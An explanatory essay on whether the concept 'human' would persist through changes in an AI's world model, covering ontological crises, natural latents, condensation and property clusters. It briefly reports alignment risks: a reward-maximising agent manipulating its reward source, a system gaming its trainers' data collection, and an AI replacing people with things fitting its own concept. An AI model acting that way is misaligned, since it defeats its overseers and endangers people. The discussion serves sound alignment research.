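# Is “human” a natural abstraction that survives changes in an AI's world model?

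## What does it mean to ask whether “human” is a natural abstraction?

Many proposed goals for advanced AI systems mention humans, such as keeping humans safe, consulting them before acting, or working out what humanity wants and helping to bring it about. A system can pursue such a goal only if its world model, the internal picture it uses to predict what will happen next, contains something that stands for “human”. But world models change as systems learn. A system that at first represents people as solid, separate bodies may later describe the same part of the world in terms of cells or quantum fields, without necessarily labelling anything “human”. The goal's wording would be unchanged, but the model might no longer contain what the goal refers to.

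The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to think this need not happen. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), developed it in a series of online essays from 2020 on. If the hypothesis is right, the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are worth having, and a wide range of learners, including human brains and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones. Such concepts are called *natural abstractions*. Asking whether “human” is a natural abstraction means asking whether a capable learner would form the concept because of how the world is, and whether it would still have the concept after its model of the world became much more detailed.

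### Ontologies and latent variables

An *ontology*, as alignment researchers use the word, is the set of concepts a world model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology has pieces and squares, and a physicist's has particles and fields. *Ontology refinement* is the change in those concepts as a learner finds out more. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk website, distinguishes these changes from ordinary changes in belief. Someone who learns that a dog named Fido exists has added an item to their world model, whereas someone who concludes that dogs don't exist and that the category was always an illusion has changed their ontology. The essay describes a worrying case in which an AI's builders specify its safety properties well, but its ontology later shifts until it no longer includes human beings. The AI's behavior would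 then be hard to predict and might be catastrophic.

Words often outlive the ideas behind them as scientists refine their theories. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) points out that "atom" comes from the Greek for indivisible and "planet" from the Greek for wanderer. So if an AI kept the word "human" as its world model changed, that would be little evidence that it had kept the same concept.

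Any system has to infer that a being is human, because its sensors record only data such as pixels and sound pressure. From these data, an observer can establish the being's *traits*, which are its observable properties, such as its face, its speech or (with better instruments) its genome. "Human" is a *latent variable*, or latent for short, which is a quantity that a model infers to explain its observations but does not observe. For example, a die's unknown bias is a latent that can explain why sixes keep turning up. Similarly, inferring that certain beings are human would explain why a certain kind of face, speech and genome so often occur together. People's values are about latents too. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, remarks that people care about trees, cars and other people, and do not care directly about low-level quantum states. A goal that expresses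 those values therefore has to refer to something that the AI's model infers, and another model may infer other things.

Some proposals require an AI to have the concept “human” before it can work out its goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to their own ideals. According to LessWrong's entry on the proposal, the AI would act only on the parts of those wishes that cohere. The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose values the builders tell such an AI to work out and act on. If the AI's concept of “human” includes too few or too many beings, the error occurs before the AI starts reasoning about values.

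### De Blanc's ontological crisis

The name for the problem comes from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of the world is, written in the terms of the agent's ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology, the rule may be undefined in the new one, and the agent cannot plan until it has a way to score outcomes again. His first example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep some region at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum ontology, and the new model may not mention them at all.

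One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of sensory input, the one part of an ontology that doesn't change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may seek to manipulate whatever produces the signal. The equivalent for a goal about people would be to define it by the sight and sound of humans rather than by the humans themselves.

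De Blanc tried translation instead, on a deliberately small example. The agent's model has a corridor of four places. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for two probabilistic maps, one from the new places to the old and one back, so that either model could stand in for the other. For example, translating a new place into the old model, predicting the effect of a step there and translating the answer back should come close to the new model's own prediction. The best of ten runs matched each end, and the place next to it, with its old counterpart. The new middle place had no counterpart, so it was mapped to the two old inner places with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map the right end gets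 a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

This works so well partly because a sensor directly detects the right end in both the old model and the new one. If the goal had been to stand one step short of the right end, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth place and about one half to the new middle place, although nobody had decided that the middle was half as good. "Human" looks more like this case, because no sensor detects it and a finer ontology may include beings that only partly match the old concept. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He wanted to open the subject and hoped others would do better.

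### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translating concepts gets harder the more the new ontology differs from the old one. But if capable learners consistently learn the same concepts, much of the work is finding which concept in the new ontology matches the old one.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, uses trees to explain why learners might do so. Calling a heap of atoms “a tree” leaves out the positions of its molecules and the pattern of its bark. A distant observer loses very little by this, because the jostling of air molecules in between would have drowned out most of those details anyway. Only a short summary reaches distant places, and a system with limited memory does better to store that summary than the detail. This holds even though trees are messy products of evolution. Wentworth then applies the same reasoning to people. The concept “human” summarises whatever about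 one human is relevant to far-away humans, and he thinks it “pretty obvious” that “human” is a natural abstraction in the same way as “tree”. He bases this judgement on analogy, and the essay offers no test of it for “human”.

A year later, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divided the idea into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, when balls bounce in a box, chaos soon wipes out all trace of where each ball started and leaves only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility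 as empirical matters. He regards convergence as more mathematical and would like to have theorems about it, with experiments helping to show which theorems to look for.

Even if the world abstracts well and learners converge on the same concepts, the everyday concept of “human” could easily be missing from them. Every capable learner might form one concept of a certain species of primate and another of a being that talks and makes plans, but none that covers exactly what people mean by the word.

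*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) identifies further assumptions in Wentworth's view, including that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's rotation speed or its temperature, but it could also track a weighted blend of the two, and varying the weights gives an endless family of slightly different quantities. The hypothesis needs learners to settle on speed and temperature rather than the blends. This assumption matters a great deal for “human” because if nearby concepts form a smooth range, each a little more inclusive than the last, two systems could agree about almost everybody now alive and still disagree about an embryo or an emulated mind (a hypothetical software copy of a human mind that runs without a human body).

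In the discussion of his 2021 post, Wentworth defended the claim that abstractions are discrete. He argued that people learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless there were few candidate meanings. Other participants objected that cultures and academic fields differ in their abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. One commenter cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars, a method Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding. Another proposed distinguishing a “useful abstraction hypothesis”, that short summaries make good predictions, from a “unique abstraction hypothesis”, that there is only one natural set of them. The success of science supports the first hypothesis, but an AI builder who wants the machine's concept of “human” to match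 ours needs something much closer to the second.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a rival account of why learners agree, comparing it to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both have to move fast through water, but their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, evolved a quite different one. Learners may likewise converge on a concept because they face similar data and pressures, even though the world alone does not determine the result. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker view equally well. The two views differ on what happens when conditions change, because a concept that depends on shared pressures may not survive a new architecture, a new training objective or strong optimisation. Even if two present-day systems had the same concept of “human”, we could then infer rather little about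 their successors.

### Conditional independence and entropy

To test these claims, researchers need an exact way of stating that a summary captures everything relevant, and that one system's concept determines another's.

Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third when this is true for anyone who already knows the third. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates this with a die of unknown bias. To someone who doesn't know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, so the rolls are not independent. To someone who knows the exact bias, earlier rolls don't help predict the next one, so the rolls are conditionally independent given the bias.

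*Entropy* measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, the most that a single yes-or-no answer can resolve. Eight equally likely outcomes have three bits, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy of Y given X, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If it is zero, X determines Y. Since real concepts rarely match exactly, Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy to measure how far one latent falls short of determining another. Their theorems about which latents carry over between models allow for such errors.

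Conditional entropy is an average, which matters for a concept with disputed edges. Suppose one system's description of a being determines whether another system classifies it as human, except for one rare kind of being. That kind makes up a thousandth of all cases, and the second system is equally likely to classify its members as human or not human. The conditional entropy is then 0.001 bits, so the two concepts nearly coincide by this measure even though an entire class of beings remains undecided.

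### Four separate questions

Discussions of whether “human” is a natural abstraction tend to conflate four questions: whether a given system has a concept of “human”, whether different systems have the same one, whether the concept persists through ontology refinement, and whether the system's goal refers to it.

Good predictions do not show that a system has the concept “human”. *Alignment By Default* imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about those people, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a person. Correct use of the word is not enough either. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label “wolf” to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Researchers therefore look at a neural network's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes from each input.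 A *representation* is the pattern in those numbers that stands for a particular thing. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction (a weighted combination of units), that responds to something recognisable. Wentworth was optimistic about trees because networks optimised only for prediction turned out to have simple features for them. But one unit often takes part in many features, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to separate them. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a much longer list of features, with only a few active at any time. Even a clean “human” feature would leave some doubt, since Rane and colleagues caution that a humanlike arrangement of representations does not guarantee that a model uses the concept in a humanlike way.

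Two systems can agree on every case they observe and still have different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated a similar problem with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a temporal stage of a rabbit, or an undetached rabbit part, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. Likewise, two world models can make identical predictions using different latents. One AI might classify beings as human by ancestry and another by bodily form, and they would agree about every person now living. They would disagree only about a being that had human ancestry without human form, or the reverse.

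A concept can survive new discoveries about the things it covers. Wentworth notes in the 2021 discussion that when people put wood under a microscope and found cells, they concluded that they had learned something new about trees, not that trees did not exist and the things in the forest had been "cell-trees" all along. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of everyday perceptual kinds, including people, will also persist, because a more advanced learner may find no better way to recognise members of these kinds than the one humans already use. The essay does expect a powerful AI to replace many of our theoretical concepts. Its prediction about everyday kinds is a conjecture about how well a learner can pick people out, and it does not address whether a much more powerful learner would still have any use for the category.

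Even if the answer to every question so far is yes, that doesn't settle what the system's goal is. A system could understand human values without acting on them, as a swindler can understand his victim's interests. In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, if optimised for prediction, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and then only a 10–20% chance that further training would lead a system to act on it. He worried that any data about what people want is a proxy. The data would have to be good enough for the system to do well by using its concept of human values, but not good enough for it to do even better by modelling how the trainers collected the data. Yudkowsky expects far less overlap between human and machine concepts than Wentworth does, but in the comments on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024),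 they nearly agree that machine-learning training can't be trusted to aim an AI robustly in a direction its builders choose, even if a workable translation of the builders' concept exists inside the system. Wentworth also warns in the post that if an AI's goal refers to its own concept of “human”, and that concept differs from ours, the AI might replace us with things that fit its version.

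## When does a concept carry over to a new world model?

Nobody can inspect the concepts an AI will have after several more years of learning, so a guarantee that it will still have "human" would have to hold for any concepts its later world model might use. Wentworth and Lorell proved a guarantee of this kind in 2025. If a latent in one model meets a certain condition, every other model in a broad class contains enough information to work out its value. They also showed that no weaker condition would do.

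### Two agents who make the same predictions

The proof concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They might be a person and an AI, or the same AI before and after its ontology changes. Both models cover two observables, X1 and X2, such as the contents of two places, or of one place at two times. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, but their latent variables can be completely different.

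Wentworth and Lorell require only that each latent fully explain any connection between X1 and X2. If seeing X1 would help Alice predict X2, both her latent and Bob's must account for that. Wentworth and Lorell then ask what Alice's latent must be like for her to be sure that Bob's determines it, when she knows only that Bob's meets this requirement.

The solution uses two conditions. One is *mediation*, which requires X1 and X2 to be independent given the latent L: P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L). For example, a die's bias mediates between two sets of rolls. Most real latents satisfy this only approximately, so mediation has an error term. With two observables, the error is the average number of bits of information that X1 still provides about X2 once L is known.

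*Redundancy* requires that L can be worked out from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. The error term here is an upper bound on both conditional entropies, H(L|X1) and H(L|X2).

Mediation requires a latent to include everything that X1 and X2 have in common, while redundancy stops it from including anything else. A latent that recorded every detail of X1 would mediate perfectly, because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. But it would fail redundancy, because X2 isn't enough to work out all those details. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information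 about those in a distant one.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X1 and X2, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. Suppose someone knows M but is still unsure of R. She looks at X1 and works out R from it. She has then also learned something about X2, because X2 has to fit the same value of R. But since M mediates, X1 adds no information about X2 beyond what she could already get from M. This is a contradiction, so anyone who knows M can already work out R.

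The same argument works when the conditions hold only approximately, and gives a limit on how uncertain R can be:

H(R|M) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The redundancy error counts twice because the argument relies on working out R from X1 and also from X2.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant latent. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over X1 and X2, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in labelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

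Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 is the first batch of flips, X2 is the second, and R is the median of the first batch. The coin's bias is the mediator, and its error is exactly zero because the batches are independent given the bias.

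The first batch determines its own median. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but the two may differ if the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible coins, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since only one of the batches leaves any uncertainty about R, a more careful count lowers this limit to 0.058 bits. The true figure, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, is about 0.04 bits.

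Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips give a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so roughly 6% of coins are too close to fair for us to tell from one batch which side is more likely. The uncertainty approaches a full bit for those coins and is close to zero for the rest. Here too, the average error is small even though a few cases remain almost completely uncertain.

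### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent is natural over X1 and X2. Then it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. This holds for any latent of Bob's that explains the connection between X1 and X2.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2, and she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, since X1 is trivially a mediator, or X2 for the same reason. X1 and X2 must therefore each determine Alice's latent on their own. This makes her latent redundant as well as a mediator, so it is natural. A scientist or AI builder who wants a concept to survive translation into any later model of this kind needs a natural latent, unless they can rule out some of those models in advance.

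The result guarantees that Alice's latent can be worked out from Bob's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice has never thought of. This suits ontology refinement, in which the later model should contain more information about people than the earlier one did. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could also use the result to check whether the concepts of a current theory will carry over to theories that nobody has thought of yet.

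### Agreeing on the predictions and on the parts

The two models must agree about X1 and X2 but may disagree about everything else. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but assumes that this agreement is exact. This limits its use for ontology refinement, because learners usually change their models to get better predictions. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the agent believes there are four places and then discovers a fifth. Its old and new models predict different sequences of observations, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. The theorem covers the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly, and a concept of "human" based on those parts is more likely to carry over than one based on predictions the new model overturns.

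Alice and Bob also need to divide what they observe into the same X1 and X2. Jenner and colleagues show why with an example in their 2023 critique of Wentworth's work. Suppose that two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and the distance between the two. The centre of mass shows which side the pair is on but the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

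Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of space. One of the critics was not convinced, since it seems perfectly reasonable to describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and this description mixes the states of all the particles. The 2025 paper does not settle the disagreement, since Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree, or will converge, on some division.

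The size of the parts matters too. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if each of 1,000 die rolls counts as a separate observable, their error limit is poor, because it grows with the number of observables. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives a much better limit. The agents themselves have to find parts that are large enough to reveal the latent and separate enough to be independent once the latent is known.

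### When there is no natural latent

Some systems have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias are a simple example. The bias mediates between the flips, but no single flip reveals it. Any other candidate would have to be computable from the first flip alone. That flip holds only one bit, so the candidate could only be the result of the flip or a constant. The result of the first flip isn't redundant, because the other two flips don't reveal it. A constant is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the flips are correlated. Translation can still work well in such a system, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

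An exact natural latent over X1 and X2 is a quantity that has the same value whether it is calculated from X1 or from X2, and given which X1 and X2 are independent. So some combinations of values must never occur. For example, two chunks of gas at equilibrium never have temperatures of 10°C and 20°C. If every combination were possible, the quantity would have to be constant, and it would be a natural latent only if X1 and X2 were already independent. Approximate natural latents need the mismatched combinations to be very rare, which for "human" would mean traits that almost always occur together.

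The theory is weaker for the many everyday traits that are only probabilistic evidence for what they indicate. In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser kind of natural latent, for which X1 and X2 each give about the same evidence, even if neither settles the latent's value. The exact bias of a coin is an example, because two long batches of flips lead to similar estimates but neither determines the tenth decimal place. The looser kind gives less satisfying guarantees. A proof that any system with an approximate latent of the looser kind also has one of the stricter kind would extend the 2025 theorems to many more cases. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had such a proof, but in an update to the forum version of the paper they report that it had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

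An online commenter objected that "this is a dog" is not redundant across a dog's atoms. An atom in a given state could equally be part of a cat or an elephant, although all the atoms together show that it is a dog. Bigger chunks help, especially if they contain DNA, but the commenter thought they would not always be enough. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, one arm might be in the same position whether the machine was gathering resources or travelling, and perhaps no small part would show which it was doing. Such information is *synergistic*, meaning that several parts reveal it together but none does alone.

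Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. A weaker condition requires only that one can still work out the latent after losing any one part, but he finds this far too weak because people can recognise a dog with much more than one atom missing. He would like a condition in between, perhaps that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version of this fails because information can be spread over a large set of variables so that any 2% of them reveal it but no single one reveals anything. This requires each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so Wentworth hopes that a reasonable limit on how much each can hold would make the condition work. Until someone proves that, a practical alternative is to choose larger parts, such as a genome or a face, though the guarantee then depends on which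 parts one chooses.

### Having the information without having the concept

The theorem does not exclude a model like Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation, which determines who is human although nothing in it picks out the people. In the proof, Bob's latent can be X1 itself, meaning he keeps the raw data and forms no concepts from it in the ordinary sense. Alice's latent still counts as translatable into his model. "Bob's latent" also covers everything he uses to connect X1 with X2, taken together, so Alice's concept might correspond to a complicated combination of his concepts rather than to any single one.

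An example from Jenner and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. A *one-way permutation* scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled data still contains all the information in the original, so the conditional entropy of the original given the scrambled data is zero. If a future AI's world model held "human" only in a form like this, the theorem's guarantee would hold, but the AI's builders could not find the concept or use it to specify a goal. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023 and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorems still concern only how much information one latent holds about another, so the criticism applies to them too.

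Wentworth and Lorell offer reasons to expect real systems to represent natural latents directly. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, but can pass on only a little information, will tend to keep the smallest summary that is enough for the prediction, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system that must reach the same conclusion when some of its inputs are missing will tend to track what it can learn from any of them, and a natural latent is the largest such latent. They present this as intuition, and convergence was not the paper's main subject.

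The argument from limited capacity also fits some everyday concepts badly. Dogs share a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers, yet people organise their thinking around the concept "dog". They seem to use the latent as a placeholder, confident that dogs share something without knowing most of what it is. It is an open question why this is useful. An AI may well do the same with "human", so the concept could guide its predictions long before it knew much about what humans share.

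### What the 2025 paper settles

The 2025 paper also addresses some of the other objections that Jenner and colleagues raised in 2023. At the time, many of Wentworth's results applied only in an infinite limit. His Telephone Theorem, for instance, shows that as information passes along an endless chain of intermediaries, each piece is in the long run either perfectly conserved or completely lost. The critics objected that most interesting abstractions matter at moderate distances. A gear's speed is relevant to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out every trace of it long before it could reach another galaxy. Presumably the same goes for most facts about people. Wentworth agreed with the critics and said the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems answer the objection because they apply to a finite number of observables and have explicit error bounds.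 They also come with full proofs, whereas the critics had found only sketches for earlier results of this kind.

The critics also noted that no theorem showed that learners converge on the same abstractions, and this is still true. The 2025 result assumes two agents whose models already meet its conditions, and it does not explain how training would produce such models. It also does not show that natural latents are small compared with the systems they summarise. Wentworth once described that claim as basically proven, but conceded after the critique that he had been overexcited.

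Progress on discreteness is partial. If an exact natural latent exists over a given pair of observables, it is unique apart from labelling, so there is no continuous range of alternatives. But several slightly different latents could all meet the conditions approximately, and the theorem limits only their average disagreement. A different pair of observables can also have a different natural latent, so two agents might each have one that roughly matches the word "human" without having the same one.

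### Condensation

The critics also complained that Wentworth's mathematics defined all the shared information in a system at once, without covering how it divides into separate concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with that division more directly.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Material that several answers share should therefore have its own notebook, because otherwise the clerk fetches it several times for a visitor who asks several of those questions.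 For example, questions about fluids and about populations might both need differential equations, so that subject should have its own notebook with both tags.

Condensation differs from ordinary data compression, which tries to make the whole collection as short as possible. One usually has to unpack a compressed file completely before using it to answer any question. In a follow-up post, *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski says condensation adds "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

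*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a worked example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three more coin flips each choose one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". This makes four bits in all, one for the topic and one for each word. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word. Looking up the first two words then requires reading four bits, although together they contain only three, because both entries include the topic. Now suppose that the topic has its own entry, tagged with all three words, and each word's entry holds only the remaining bit. Looking up any combination of words then requires reading exactly as many bits as those words contain. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, the first word's entry has to include the topic too, and looking up the first two words again requires reading four bits.

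A set of latents is a *perfect condensation* if answering each question requires reading as little information as possible, as in the version where the topic has its own entry for all three words. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match cumulatively. A concept about a narrow set of variables, together with all the broader concepts above it, determines the corresponding group of concepts in the other condensation, and vice versa. A version of the theorem with error terms covers nearly perfect condensations.

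The two theories are closely related. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) proves that any approximate natural latent yields an approximate condensation with twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Perfect condensation also requires a form of redundancy, because each latent must be recoverable from any single variable it contributes to. In the word example, the topic is a natural latent over the three words, since each word reveals the topic and the words are independent given the topic.

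Condensation adds structure at several levels. The *Summary* gives the example of 36 points that fall into four clusters, which themselves form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for the centre of each cluster, another for the centre of each group, and another for the shape that all the clusters share. A single natural latent for the whole set would have to combine these. Living things have such levels too, since poodles share some features with all dogs and others only with other poodles. With condensation, agents can in principle agree on both levels.

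The theory has serious limits. Demski notes that some systems have no perfect condensation, even approximately, because they contain synergistic information. Suppose two coins land independently and a light comes on only if they differ. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no pair has anything in common to put in a shared entry. Yet any two of them determine the third. If each has its own entry, a question about all three takes three bits to answer, although the system contains only two. A single two-bit entry tagged with all three would fix that, but a question about one variable would then take two bits instead of one. No system of tags minimizes the bits needed for every question. There is no natural latent over the three variables either, for much the same reason that single atoms don't reveal a dog. Demski also points out that condensation ignores how much computation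 is needed, so a concept in a practically unreadable form is as much of a problem here as it is for natural latents.

Eisenstat's theorem has hardly been tested on real systems so far. The experiments in *Elementary Condensation* used the scoring rule to compare methods of extracting features from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It did better than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. But principal component analysis scored higher when the shared concept was which of 50 words came first in a list. The sparse autoencoder had split that one concept into many yes-or-no features, each firing for a single word. So the concepts that researchers find inside a model depend partly on their tools. The experiments did not test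 whether two good condensations agree, which is the claim that bears on shared concepts.

Both theories also start from a given set of variables. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and expects agents to share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski thinks the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this, since it still picks out a correct set of latents wherever a perfect condensation exists. But that set is correct only relative to the starting variables, which he suggests reading as the questions someone wants to answer. A doctor and a census-taker, for example, want to know different things about the same people. Neither agreement theorem guarantees that an AI will form our concept of "human" if it has to answer very different questions from ours.

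## Does “human” meet the conditions, and what would break them?

A concept is guaranteed to carry over only if it is a natural latent. A latent is natural over particular parts of the world, so we need to know which parts "human" is a latent over. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of "dog" in an earlier, less formal essay, and most of their reasoning applies to people too.

### The two latents in “human”

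"Dog" involves two different latents. One is the *label* of a single animal, which is whether it is a dog. The parts here are the animal's traits. An observer can tell that something is a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome, so the label is redundant across those traits. Many of them should also be independent of each other once the observer knows the animal is a dog.

The label "human" works the same way. Someone who hears a stranger talking in the next room infers that the stranger is human, and so expects a human face, hands with thumbs and a human genome. If they already know the stranger is human, they learn very little about the hands from the voice.

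The other latent is the *general properties* of the kind, such as the usual number of legs, the range of heights and the typical genome. The parts are now individual animals, and one animal isn't enough to reveal the general properties, because any given dog might have three legs. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take each part to be a large random sample of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Two random samples of 10,000 people would also give about the same average height and proportion of left-handers. Close relatives resemble one another in ways the general properties don't explain, but random samples from a large population contain few close relatives.

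Redundancy across samples also helps to explain why people need only a handful of examples to learn a word. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, and learning an arbitrary rule from labels alone would take around 2^8,000,000 examples. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people do nearly all the learning before they hear the word, by noticing patterns that other people also notice. Since no two people have seen the same dogs, those patterns have to show up in almost any large sample.

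A learner can revise the general properties without changing any labels, as people did when they discovered that wood is made of cells. A goal about people usually depends on both latents. An AI needs the label to identify whom to protect, and the general properties to predict what would hurt them.

### Circular definitions

This seems circular. The general properties of humans are whatever large samples of humans have in common, so we have to know who is human to measure them. But we decide whether a being is human by comparing it with those properties.

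Clustering algorithms involve the same circularity but still find clusters. Yudkowsky, in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, pictures each thing as a point in a space whose dimensions are its properties. Robins and sparrows are close together in the middle of the bird cluster, and penguins and ostriches are in smaller clusters farther out. In his account, the clusters exist first, and people form a category that roughly fits them. A standard clustering algorithm starts with estimated centres for the clusters. It assigns each point to a cluster, recalculates the centres from the assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

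One reader of the dog essay thought this was still circular. Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty. For example, the equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 define each number in terms of the other, and only x = 6 and y = 3 satisfy both. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are equivalent, so they leave both numbers undetermined. A pair can also have more than one solution, as x = y² and y = x do when both numbers are 0 or both are 1. Clustering can have several solutions too, because different starting guesses may lead to different clusters. Wentworth and Lorell expect few solutions in practice, with most clusters matching from one run to the next.

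The same reader raised a second objection that is harder to answer. Someone who chooses to look at genomes, fur and barking already has a good idea of what dogs are like, so the algorithm has only moved the problem from choosing objects to choosing properties. Wentworth agreed that choosing properties is a separate problem, but answered that the choice makes little difference, because clustering by genome and clustering by face and bark both pick out the dogs. He and Lorell allow that different properties sometimes produce different clusters. Whether "human" is a natural abstraction therefore depends heavily on whether bodily traits and mental traits pick out the same beings. At present they very nearly do, and it would be useful to know why.

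### Why human traits go together

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in the 1980s that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. According to *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*, he held that such a kind has a family of properties that often occur together, either because some of them tend to bring about the others, or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all, or both.

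*When Traditional Essentialism Fails* (Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, 2007) gives *Homo sapiens* as an example. Members of a species resemble one another partly because they descend from the same founding population. Interbreeding spreads useful new genes through the species and tends to suppress genes incompatible with the common ones. Members also face similar pressures from their surroundings and similar constraints on how their bodies can develop. A human genome, a human face and the capacity for speech go together because the same processes of reproduction and development produce all three.

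No single trait is necessary for membership. Wilson and colleagues imagine a kind with ten typical properties, labelled a to j. One member might have only a, c, e and g while another has only b, d, f and h, so they share none. To tell whether both belong, biologists have to find out how the properties depend on one another and how much of that causal structure remains when some are missing, because counting properties won't show this. On this account, there will also be borderline cases, and in some of them there is no fact for further research to discover.

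Boyd's account supports redundancy, since traits with a common cause are evidence for one another. Human traits will stay redundant in this way as long as the same processes produce them, but a different process might produce some of them without the rest.

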